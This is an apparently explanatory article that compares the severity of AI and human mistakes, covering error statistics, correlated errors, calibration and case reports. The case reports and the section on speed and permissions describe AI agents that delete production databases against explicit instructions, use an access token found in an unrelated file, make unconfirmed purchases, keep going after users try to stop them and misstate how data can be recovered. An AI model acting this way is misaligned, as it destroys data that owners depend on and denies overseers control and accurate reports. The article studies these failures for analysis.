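# Mistakes by AI systems compared with human error: how severe they are

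## What makes one mistake worse than another

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions from the public, write and run software, handle customer accounts and draft medical records. They make mistakes in all of this work, as do people in the same jobs. A common claim is that the AI mistakes are worse, usually for one of three reasons: AI systems take down services or destroy data that a person would have left alone; they say things that are false or harmful, or that they had no right to say; or they miscalculate, and somebody pays or receives the wrong amount.

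There are real cases of each form. Many involve AI agents, which are language models (the programs behind chatbots) with tools and permissions that let them take actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites three well-known failures. An assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database, the live one that a business runs on, despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The researchers also tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on simulated customer service work. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all of them.

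None of this settles the claim, because the claim is a comparison. People also delete databases, give bad advice and refund the wrong amount.

### Four readings of the claim

"AI makes worse mistakes than people" can mean at least four things:

1. AI errs more often.
2. The average AI error does more harm.
3. The worst AI errors do more harm than the worst human ones.
4. AI errors do more harm in total, because people use AI for so much.

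A system can make mistakes at a lower rate than a person, and no more severe ones on average, yet do more damage in total because it handles more cases. Suppose a payroll program gets one payslip in 10,000 wrong and a clerk gets one in 1,000 wrong, with errors of the same size. If the program handles a hundred times as many payslips, it does ten times as much damage in total. Whether the program is better or worse than the clerk depends on whether they are compared by damage per payslip or by total damage.

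A few definitions keep the readings separate. The *error rate* is the share of tasks or outputs that contain a mistake. *Severity* is how much harm a mistake does once somebody, or something, has made it. *Expected harm* is the product of the two:

expected harm per task = error rate × average severity

Multiplying that by the number of tasks gives the total harm of the fourth reading. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, similarly defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines it in much the same way.

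The third reading also needs the term *tail*, which means the rare mistakes that do far more harm than the average one. An average can hide the tail completely. For example, one system might make 100 errors costing $10,000 each, while another makes 99 errors costing $100 each and one costing $990,100. Both lose $1 million in total, so their average severity is identical. But the first system's owner can notice the problem after the third or fourth error and fix it, while the second system's owner gets no such warning before the $990,100 error.

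Rabanser and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to measure the safety of AI agents. For each agent, they calculated the share of tasks on which it broke a rule, such as by changing a booking without authority or skipping an identity check. They graded the worst violation in each of those tasks as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0), averaged the grades, multiplied the average by the violation rate and subtracted the result from 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, as does one that commits a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks. If the first is leaking customer files and the second is making trivial slips, few companies would consider them equally safe. The researchers kept safety out of their overall reliability score so that good behaviour elsewhere could not hide a rare catastrophe.

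The newest models broke rules markedly less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. However, the customer service test had only 26 tasks, far too few to find a one-in-a-thousand disaster. A language model graded the test, and no human agents did the same tasks.

*AI Mismatches* (2025), which offers a method for spotting harmful AI products before anyone builds them, plots the severity of errors against how common they are. Rare but severe errors might be acceptable, and so might common but mild ones, while errors both common and severe make the product harmful. That seems right, but "rare" needs a number. In aviation, as Rabanser and colleagues note, the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but nobody has agreed on a comparable figure for an AI agent with access to a company's database.

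It is also unclear how severe the worst mistakes could be. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects the harm from mistakes to grow as AI systems act more on their own, but considers it fairly implausible that a mistake alone would cause severe harm, except perhaps in military use or in research that produces dangerous technology. Severe harm here means something much worse than a lost database, so the Replit case does not contradict this assessment.

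### An example with two chatbots

In medical advice, the first two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. Before a colonoscopy, patients must follow several days of instructions about food, medication and a laxative drink, and many get them wrong. Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, tested whether language models could coach patients through it. Each model played both the coach and the patient in invented conversations. Raters with medical training checked a sample of the coach's replies against a hospital's written instructions. They counted an error as harmful if following the advice could plausibly lead to a badly prepared bowel, a broken rule about medication or fasting, or a cancelled procedure.

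Two of the models were OpenAI's o3 and Mistral's Large-2411. The study ran in 2025, and newer models have since replaced both.

| | o3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Replies checked | 231 | 251 |
| Replies with at least one error | 15 (6.5%) | 80 (31.9%) |
| Errors in total | 17 | 114 |
| Harmful errors | 11 (64.7% of errors) | 37 (32.5% of errors) |
| Replies with at least one harmful error | 10 (4.3%) | 33 (13.1%) |

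About two thirds of o3's errors were harmful, compared with a third of Mistral Large's, but o3 made far fewer errors. Of o3's replies, 6.5% were faulty, and 10 of those 15 faulty replies contained something harmful, which is 4.3% of all its replies. Of Mistral Large's replies, 31.9% were faulty, and 33 of those 80 contained something harmful, which is 13.1% of all its replies. A reply from Mistral Large was therefore about three times as likely to contain harmful advice, so o3 was the safer model to ask.

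If o3 had made 30 more errors, all harmless, the harmful share of its errors would have dropped from 65% to 23%, but no patient would have been better off. Conversely, a system that eliminates its harmless errors first will show a rising harmful share while it becomes safer. A high harmful share is therefore weak evidence against any system unless the error rate is also given. The denominator matters too, because "65% harmful" and "4% harmful" both accurately describe o3 here.

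The o3 figure is based on only 17 errors, and if the raters had judged four of them differently, the harmful share would have been 41%. They graded each error only as harmful or not, so a cancelled appointment counted the same as a missing warning about diabetes medication, and the results don't measure how common the most severe errors were. The two models also answered different questions, because each wrote its own. This may not matter much for o3, because an automated judge marked 92.4% of its replies correct on questions written by Meta's Llama 3.3, against 90.7% on its own.

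More importantly, both systems are AI, and no nurse answered the same questions. The example illustrates the difference between error rate and severity, but it doesn't show how AI compares with people.

### How people err, and how AI systems err

The standard classification of human error comes from the psychologist James Reason, and the Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000), a US report on patient safety, explains it with medical examples. In a *slip*, the action goes wrong even though the intention was right: a doctor means to write 1 mg and writes 10 mg. A *lapse* is a failure that nobody can see from outside, such as forgetting something. In a *mistake*, the action goes exactly as planned but the plan was bad: the doctor prescribes the wrong drug because the diagnosis is wrong. (In everyday speech, "mistake" covers all three.)

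The classification describes where an error comes from, which is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The Institute of Medicine warns against treating slips as minor, since patients can die from them too. Skill doesn't offer much protection either. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, observes that it is often the best people who make the worst mistakes. One plausible explanation is that the best people get the most dangerous work, which may be true of AI systems as well.

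There is no equally settled scheme for AI. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) collected more than sixty failure categories from 27 papers on AI agents and grouped them into six clusters. Three kinds of failure are especially useful for thinking about severity.

The most familiar AI mistake is *hallucination*, a fluent statement that the model's sources or the facts do not support. It does harm when someone believes it or an AI agent acts on it.

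When an AI agent mistakes one target for another, the severity depends on what it has access to. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) located the exact steps at which research agents made mistakes, which included attaching information to the wrong entity, misreading a constraint in the question, and drifting away from the set of candidates under consideration. In a written report, an error like this produces a wrong paragraph, but an agent with permission to delete things can make the same error and wipe the wrong database.

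Then there is overreach, where the agent does more than anyone asked or allowed, as in the Replit deletion and the Operator purchase.

Reason's terms apply only awkwardly to AI mistakes, because his definition of error depends on intention. When a language model writes 10 mg instead of 1 mg, it is unclear whether there was a correct intention for the output to depart from. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) avoids this problem by treating an agent's errors as observable flaws in its output or behaviour. It sorts them into four groups by the function that failed, without assuming anything like a human mind. This is enough for comparing severity, which depends on what the person or system was supposed to do, what happened, and who got hurt.

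The distinction between errors of *commission* (doing something wrong) and errors of *omission* (failing to do something needed) applies equally well to AI and human mistakes. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical test that grades errors by severity, uses it. In the colonoscopy study, omission was the most frequent kind of error across the models, and the harmful examples included never telling a patient to bring a driver. Omissions probably get less attention than they deserve because a missing sentence doesn't usually make the news the way a deleted database does.

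### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, people and the AI system get the same tasks, instructions, response format and access to tools, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They also recommend testing the whole AI system, including its built-in tools, because the model alone may behave quite differently from the product people use.

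A comparison of AI and human error needs a sensible *human baseline*, meaning how people perform on the same task under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues suggest a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. That suits their purpose of measuring general intelligence, but not the evaluation of a medical chatbot. A chatbot is better compared with the nurse who would otherwise answer the phone, or with the leaflet if no nurse is available. Leaflets do not always work well. Kaumenova and colleagues report that around 20% of colonoscopies and endoscopies at their hospital are postponed because patients have not read, understood or correctly followed the instructions. NIST acknowledges that baselines are generally hard to set, since AI systems do different tasks from people and do them differently, and adds that laboratory measurements may not match the risks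 of real use.

Whoever grades the harm from an error should not know who made it, because a grader who expects machines to be dangerous, or doctors to be careful, may see what they expect. The Institute of Medicine describes how hindsight can also bias reviewers, by making overlooked warnings seem obvious and tempting them to settle on a single cause. News reports of AI failures invite both biases, since the reader learns at once that a machine made the error and that it ended badly. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used blind grading in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, where senior physicians graded hospital records without knowing whether a doctor, GPT-5.1 or DeepSeek-V3.2 had written them. The study found more errors in the models' records but about the same harm per error.

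Of the conditions that affect how bad a mistake is, people most often forget the checks around the work. The Institute of Medicine describes an operation in which a nurse who was new to the team set up three drug pumps. The anaesthesiologist usually checked the pumps but was running late that morning and only glanced at them. During surgery, one of the drugs flowed freely into the patient, causing an overdose. The team noticed and responded, and the patient recovered.

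The severity of an error depends heavily on whether other people or safeguards catch it. Reason compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and harm usually follows only when the holes in many slices line up. The human errors that end in disaster are therefore the few that got past colleagues, alarms and procedures. An AI agent may have fewer of these defences around it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes agents completing consequential actions without pausing for human approval, carrying an unnoticed error into their next steps, and continuing when a user tried to stop them. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but still be unacceptable when it runs alone.

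There are two legitimate ways to compare the severity of human and AI mistakes. One is to give the person and the AI system the same checks, or none, and measure how bad their mistakes are. The other is to leave each with its usual checks and measure how much harm the mistakes actually cause. Customers and patients often care about the second, but its result partly reflects a company's decision to let an agent work without review. If an unsupervised agent does more damage than a supervised employee, some of the difference is due to supervision, and only a test with equal checks can show how much.

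## Why an AI mistake might do more harm than a human one, or less

AI mistakes might do more harm than human ones even if both were subject to the same checks. Many people use the same system, so they are all exposed to its faults. AI agents work fast, often with wide permissions. They also do things that no colleague would think to guard against, and they can sound certain when they are wrong. There are replies to each of these arguments, some of them good. Arguments alone can make it plausible that AI mistakes are more severe, but they can't establish how severe those mistakes are in practice.

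### One fault, many users

When a clerk in a benefits office misreads a rule, that clerk's cases come out wrong. The clerk in the next office probably reads the rule correctly, and sooner or later somebody notices the difference. If a thousand offices use the same AI model and it gets the rule wrong, they all make the same error, so comparing their decisions won't reveal it.

A correction to a shared model spreads as widely as the fault did. Once the developer fixes the model, a thousand offices start getting the rule right. Nobody can correct a thousand clerks at once, because some would miss the memo and new recruits would repeat the mistake for years. A shared fault does its harm all at once, while separate human errors do harm gradually and may never stop. Which is worse depends on how long the shared fault goes unnoticed and whether anyone can undo the damage.

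The comparison also depends on how people count mistakes. If one fault causes a thousand wrong decisions, they can be counted as a thousand ordinary mistakes or as a single very severe one. The total harm is the same, but the first count gives the AI system a high error rate and the second gives it a high severity. Counting AI mistakes by fault and human mistakes by case makes the AI ones look far worse purely because of the counting method.

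### The mathematics of correlated errors

*Correlated errors* are mistakes that tend to happen together because the systems share a model, data or design. Suppose people use a system N times, and each use fails with probability p. Let r be the correlation between any two uses, where 0 means that they fail independently and 1 means that they always fail or succeed together. The average number of failures is Np, whatever r is. The variance, which measures how widely the number of failures spreads around that average, does depend on r:

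variance = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)r]

Each of the N uses contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, for a total of Np(1 − p). Each use also forms a pair with the N − 1 others, and each pairing adds r × p(1 − p). Adding these terms gives the formula for the variance. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a typical distance from the average.

Here are the results for 1,000 uses that each have a 1% chance of failure:

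| Correlation (r) | Average number of failures | Standard deviation | Average of the squared number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 1,099 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 10,000 |

If 1,000 uses each have a 1% chance of failing and the errors are independent, usually between 4 and 16 fail. If the errors are identical, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail at once.

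If every failure costs $100, the expected cost is $1,000 in all three rows. Correlation makes the cost less predictable but no higher on average. It raises expected harm only if harm grows faster than the number of simultaneous failures. Suppose harm is the square of that number. The average of a square equals the variance plus the square of the average, so expected harm is 9.9 + 100, or about 110, for independent errors. For identical errors it is 9,900 + 100, or 10,000, about ninety times as much.

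Harm is rarely proportional to the exact square of the number of failures, but it can easily grow faster than that number. For example, a bank might make 1,000 payments a day, of which 10 are wrong on average, and have staff who can repair up to 50 a day before customers lose money. If the errors are independent, there are almost never more than 50 in a day, so customers almost never lose money. If the payments all go wrong together, then on one day in a hundred all 1,000 are wrong and the staff can't get to 950 of them, which averages 9.5 unrepaired payments a day.

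Correlation can also reduce harm. If a machine has a thousand parts, stops when any part fails, and each part has an independent 1% chance of failing, it is practically certain to stop. If the parts only ever fail together, it stops 1% of the time. Further failures do no extra harm after the first, so it is better for the failures to happen together.

With an AI system, it matters whether the thousandth failure on the same day does more harm than the first. It probably doesn't for small wrong refunds, but it probably does for hospitals that depend on the same system, because patients can't go to the next hospital if that one has failed too.

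### How correlated the errors are

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI models the same 3,957 questions, which included factual puzzles, transcripts that might show deception, and plans that might be unsafe. The correlation between the errors of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash was 0.60. The correlation between a model's errors and people's errors was 0.41, with the most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer.

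Overall accuracy was similar, at 62.5% for people and 65.3% for Sonnet, but only people were right on 12.7% of the questions and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. A person is therefore a more independent check on a model than a second model is, although a correlation of 0.41 is still far from zero, since some questions are hard for everyone. The researchers also chose tests on which models had scored below 70%, so the correlations may be different in everyday work.

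Even a thousand copies of the same model would not always fail together, because language models normally have some randomness in their answers. In a side experiment, Shi and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, the same questions five times, and its verdict changed on 37.9% of them. The r = 1 row in the table is therefore an upper limit.

The comparison between AI and human severity also needs a figure for how correlated people's errors are with each other, because the usual alternative to a thousand copies of a model is a thousand people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, comes closest to providing one. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.33 to 0.39, depending on the dataset. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

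effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

where k is the number of judges. The bracket is the same one as in the variance formula. The nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. Samples of ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8, which implies a correlation of only about 0.08 to 0.16 between people.

The test favours people, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that their errors are more independent. It treated whatever most of 100 human annotators chose as the correct answer, so mistakes that most people share did not count as mistakes. Those are the correlated ones, so the real correlation between people's errors is probably higher than the test found.

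More accurate models seem to share more of their remaining errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on picking the better of two answers. Five small open models were right 66% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56. Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors, since strong models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The experiment could not identify the cause.

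A rough calculation with the formula shows that a model with fewer but more correlated errors can still be much safer. Suppose 1,000 offices each use a different model, either all of the weaker kind or all of the stronger kind. The average number of errors falls from 340 with the weaker models to 80 with the stronger ones, but the standard deviation falls only from 212 to 203. If harm is the square of the number of errors, expected harm falls about threefold, from about 161,000 to 48,000. It would have fallen eighteenfold if the errors had been independent.

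When two AI systems get the same question wrong, they often make the same mistake, which is harder to notice than if their answers differed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The figure was 87% in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

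Asking several AI models and trusting them if they agree is a weaker safeguard than the number of models suggests. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth only about two independent votes. They were able to make smaller panels more diverse and slightly more accurate by replacing one or two strong models that duplicated each other.

### Algorithmic monoculture

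*Algorithmic monoculture* occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a region that grows only one crop. The usual worry is that a shared algorithm will likewise work well until something unexpected happens, and then fail everywhere.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both firms. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but not perfect. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest candidate left on its list.

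If two firms hire using the same algorithm, whichever goes second gets the algorithm's second choice, so a bad ranking hurts both. If the second firm uses its own evaluator instead, it gets a new assessment of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts. After hiring its first choice, the committee may do better to meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh than to take the second name on the old list.

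The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must still be better, on average, than the second choice. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is always a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by adopting, whatever the other firm does. But when both adopt it, the two make worse hires than if both had kept using human evaluators.

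This doesn't apply to an algorithm accurate enough to rank the candidates almost perfectly, because both firms will then hire well. The loss may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proved a limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare", but left the question open for other models of monoculture.

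A small total loss can still fall heavily on a few people. Kim and colleagues used real résumés to simulate a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The firms rejected the same number of applications in both cases, but the models kept rejecting the same people. The harm to an applicant probably grows faster than the number of rejections, since only the twentieth rejection leaves them without any interview.

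Not all of that 20% is error, though. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates, and competent human recruiters would have agreed about many of them.

### Speed and permissions

An AI agent can repeat an action hundreds of times before anyone looks. The damage it does before somebody stops it is roughly:

damage = errors per hour × hours until someone notices × harm per error

As with the payroll program and the clerk, a system that does more work makes more errors in total, but the damage per case is no greater. Speed makes a single mistake more severe only when one cause, such as a misread instruction, keeps producing errors until somebody steps in.

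An agent's permissions limit the damage it can do. An agent that can only read a database can't delete it. The most common reply is therefore that people choose the permissions. A company can cap refunds, require approval for deletions and keep its backups out of the agent's reach. Most companies wouldn't give a new employee unrestricted access on the first day, and if they did, they would share the blame for the result.

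Some jobs, such as repairing broken computer systems, can't be done without dangerous permissions. The software engineer Boris Tane has proposed making AI agents the first responders when an online service fails. The agents would fix what they could and call a human only for problems that were really new.

In the August blog post *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts that some teams will give AI agents permission to change live systems without asking anyone, so that the agents can repair incidents. The agents will repair many, but one day they will face an incident too complex for them. Tane expects them to call a person at that point. Hochstein worries that they will instead try to repair it and make it worse, and that people will get involved only after several failed attempts. The engineers would then have to understand the original fault and everything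 the agents had done since, perhaps while the agents kept making changes.

This is a forecast, and Hochstein doesn't estimate how likely or frequent it would be. Engineers can also make an outage worse while trying to fix it. Hochstein thinks the difference is that people know how to reason about their colleagues' behaviour. The post cites security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents pursued their goals in ways a person would not have. Hochstein points out that everyone would call it unreasonable if a teammate used previously unknown software flaws to break through internal security just to get some work done. Hochstein also expects agents to become harder to predict as they become more capable.

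If Hochstein is right, limiting permissions is harder than it sounds, because a company has to anticipate what an agent might do with them.

### Mistakes no colleague would make

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, security expert Bruce Schneier and co-author Sanders (2025) argued that AI mistakes differ from human ones in their weirdness, not their frequency or severity. Their essay is therefore not evidence that AI mistakes are more severe.

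Whether an AI mistake does more or less harm than a human one depends mainly on the checks against it. Over centuries, people have developed ways to guard against human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers, who make more errors if they do one task for too long. Surgical teams count their instruments to avoid leaving any inside a patient. These checks work because human error follows patterns. People make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, make several related mistakes together, and get worse when tired. They also often admit when they don't know something.

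Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make errors at seemingly random times and across all subjects. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it will sound equally confident in both cases. Safeguards against human fatigue, such as rotating casino dealers, don't prevent these errors because models don't get tired.

An AI mistake can do more harm than a similar human one if it gets past a check that would have caught the human one. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues make this argument about AI agents that do safety research. They expect reviewers to struggle with errors that a human wouldn't make, even ones that would be easy to correct. For example, an agent might write a test for whether another model is secretly scheming and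 name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a reviewer probably wouldn't look for it.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about errors that look normal. Developers train models partly on human approval, which discourages the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Reviewers may also have to hurry because agents produce so much work. The researchers give arguments for both concerns but no measurements.

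Strange errors are often easy to spot. Schneier and Sanders mention chatbots that told people to eat rocks or put glue on pizza, and readers need no special procedure to catch these. The danger is greater when an AI agent acts on its own output before anyone has read it.

People can also invent new checks for AI mistakes. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers. No human expert would put up with such repeated questioning. This method should reduce random errors but not those the model repeats every time.

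AI errors may also be more like human errors than they seem. Schneier and Sanders note that the wording of a question can change a model's answer, just as it can change people's answers in opinion polls. The 0.41 correlation between models and people also means that they tend to fail on the same questions. Models' errors also cluster. On one of Kohli's datasets, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. But finding these clusters with an answer key doesn't mean that someone could predict them before relying on a model.

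### Whether confidence falls when a model is likely to be wrong

Schneier and Sanders's point about confidence is easier to test. When a person says "I'm not sure", others may check the answer and stop an error before it does harm, but a system that sounds equally sure of everything gives no such warning. Researchers study this as *calibration*. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of a large set of answers, about 80% will be right.

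*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, which newer ones have since replaced. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. Their confidence fell on harder questions, but not by enough to match their lower accuracy. In one test, the models guessed how long a person would live, given the person's sex and current age, and estimated the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within one year, their average estimate was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. On easy questions, the models tended to be underconfident. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

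Ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and a score of 52.8% on the lifespan test as a whole. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, averaged 53.5% confidence and a score of 54.2%. Schneier and Sanders's description seems to fit the older chat models much better than the reasoning models.

Direct comparisons with people are rare. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 200 questions to 15 models and one human volunteer. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 0.103, and the volunteer scored 0.105. A person who guessed among four options and reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite,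 scored 0.367.

The volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. To get nearly the same score with fewer right answers, the volunteer must have been better at telling good answers from bad ones. But this result comes from one person, who had a minute per question and internet access.

AI models' confidence is starting to match their accuracy more closely, at least on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that models tested in June 2026 were overconfident by up to 29 percentage points. Among the leading models tested in July, the gap between confidence and accuracy was almost zero, and for GPT-5.6-sol it was 0.1 points.

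Other results are worse. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six labs answered questions for which the evidence was hard to find, and they were right far less often than their stated confidence implied. They gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and only 9% a confidence below 50. The 72% figure alone doesn't show overconfidence, since a model that was always 90% confident and right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, yet all its errors would be confident ones. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) also reports that models adjust their confidence poorly after seeing how they did on earlier questions. The research it cites did not observe this limitation in people.

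On the hardest problems, a model can greatly overestimate its chances of success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a leading model to estimate its chances of solving each of 87 open problems in mathematics, then had it try them. Its average estimate was 61.7%, and it solved nine problems, or 10.3%. Solving nine open problems is impressive, but the forecast was poor. The estimates were still somewhat informative. In pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the model had given the solved one a higher estimate about 71% of the time, so a user could learn to discount its estimates.

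Overconfidence about a mathematical proof does little harm if someone checks the proof before using it. Overconfidence would matter much more in Hochstein's scenario, where Tane's plan depends on an agent calling a person when it meets a problem it can't solve. An agent that put its chance of success at 62% when the real chance was 10% might well keep trying.

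## Outages and deleted data in case reports

A report on a single incident can show how an AI mistake caused damage, including what access the agent had, what it did, how long a service was down and whether anyone recovered the data. It can't show how often such mistakes happen, because nobody counts the times an agent worked on a company's servers and nothing went wrong. It also can't show what a person would have done in the agent's place.

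Since mid-2025, AI agents have wiped several live databases, and in the best-documented cases the owners got their data back. The outages that disrupted airlines, courts and hospitals in November 2026 did far more harm, and investigators have so far not traced any of them to an AI agent.

### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to Tom's Hardware, on the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It did this during a freeze on all changes, despite an instruction in capital letters to change nothing without explicit permission.

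The agent was then wrong about recovering the data as well. It replied that Replit's rollback function would not work in this situation, but Lemkin restored the data manually, according to Fortune. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the company had backups and that users could restore a whole project with one click. The Stack dismissed the affair as overblown and suggested that Lemkin had not read the manual. That criticism is a little harsh, since he had just asked the product how it worked, but the lasting damage was small. The false answer was potentially the more harmful mistake, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that could still be recovered.

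News reports emphasized the agent's apology, in which it wrote that it had panicked. The apology is poor evidence about the cause, because a language model asked why it did something produces a plausible explanation that may not match what led to the action. Masad's more useful explanation was that an agent working on the development version of an app could reach the production database. Replit responded by automatically separating development from production, improving its rollback system and starting work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

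Seven months later, an agent wiped the platform behind DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses on data engineering. Its owner, Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, gives an unusually complete account. Grigorev was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The work used Terraform, a tool that compares a written description of the servers someone wants with a record of the servers they already have, and then creates or deletes servers until the two match. The record is called the state file. On the evening of February 26, 2026, things went as follows:

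1. Claude advised keeping the new website separate from the course platform. Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing servers as missing and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items and stopped the process, but some duplicates already existed.
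3. Grigorev told Claude to find the duplicates and delete only those, and meanwhile copied the old state file to the new computer.
4. Claude unpacked the old file and put it in place of the current one. Grigorev didn't notice. The old file listed the real course platform.
5. Claude had trouble deleting the duplicates one at a time and proposed to have Terraform destroy them, since Terraform had created them. This sounded logical to Grigorev, who let it go ahead.

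The command deleted the database, the network around it and all the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to a faster support plan, which added about 10% to the cloud bill. Amazon's staff found a copy of the database that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

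Grigorev blamed himself for letting an agent run destructive commands before he had read the plan, and for trusting untested backups. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

The PocketOS case was much faster, with the deletion taking nine seconds. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had run into a mismatch between login credentials during a routine task. It found an access token, which works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to send a deletion command to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.

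The rental companies lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some couldn't find records for customers who had come to pick up cars. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) reports that key systems were down for more than 30 hours. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, at first thought the newest usable backup was three months old. On April 27 he announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

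Several people had made this deletion easier. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete data. The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, asked why PocketOS was storing the token in its code. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, concedes that Railway offered narrower tokens but did not make it obvious which one to choose. Railway also gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but no time to undo one that a program made through an older interface. It has since given both 48 hours.

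This agent also produced a confession, which Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes at length. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test copy, and that its instructions forbade destructive commands nobody had asked for. The guess is as hard to verify as the Replit agent's panic, but the instructions are easier to check. If the agent quoted them accurately, a written rule failed to stop it, as in Lemkin's case.

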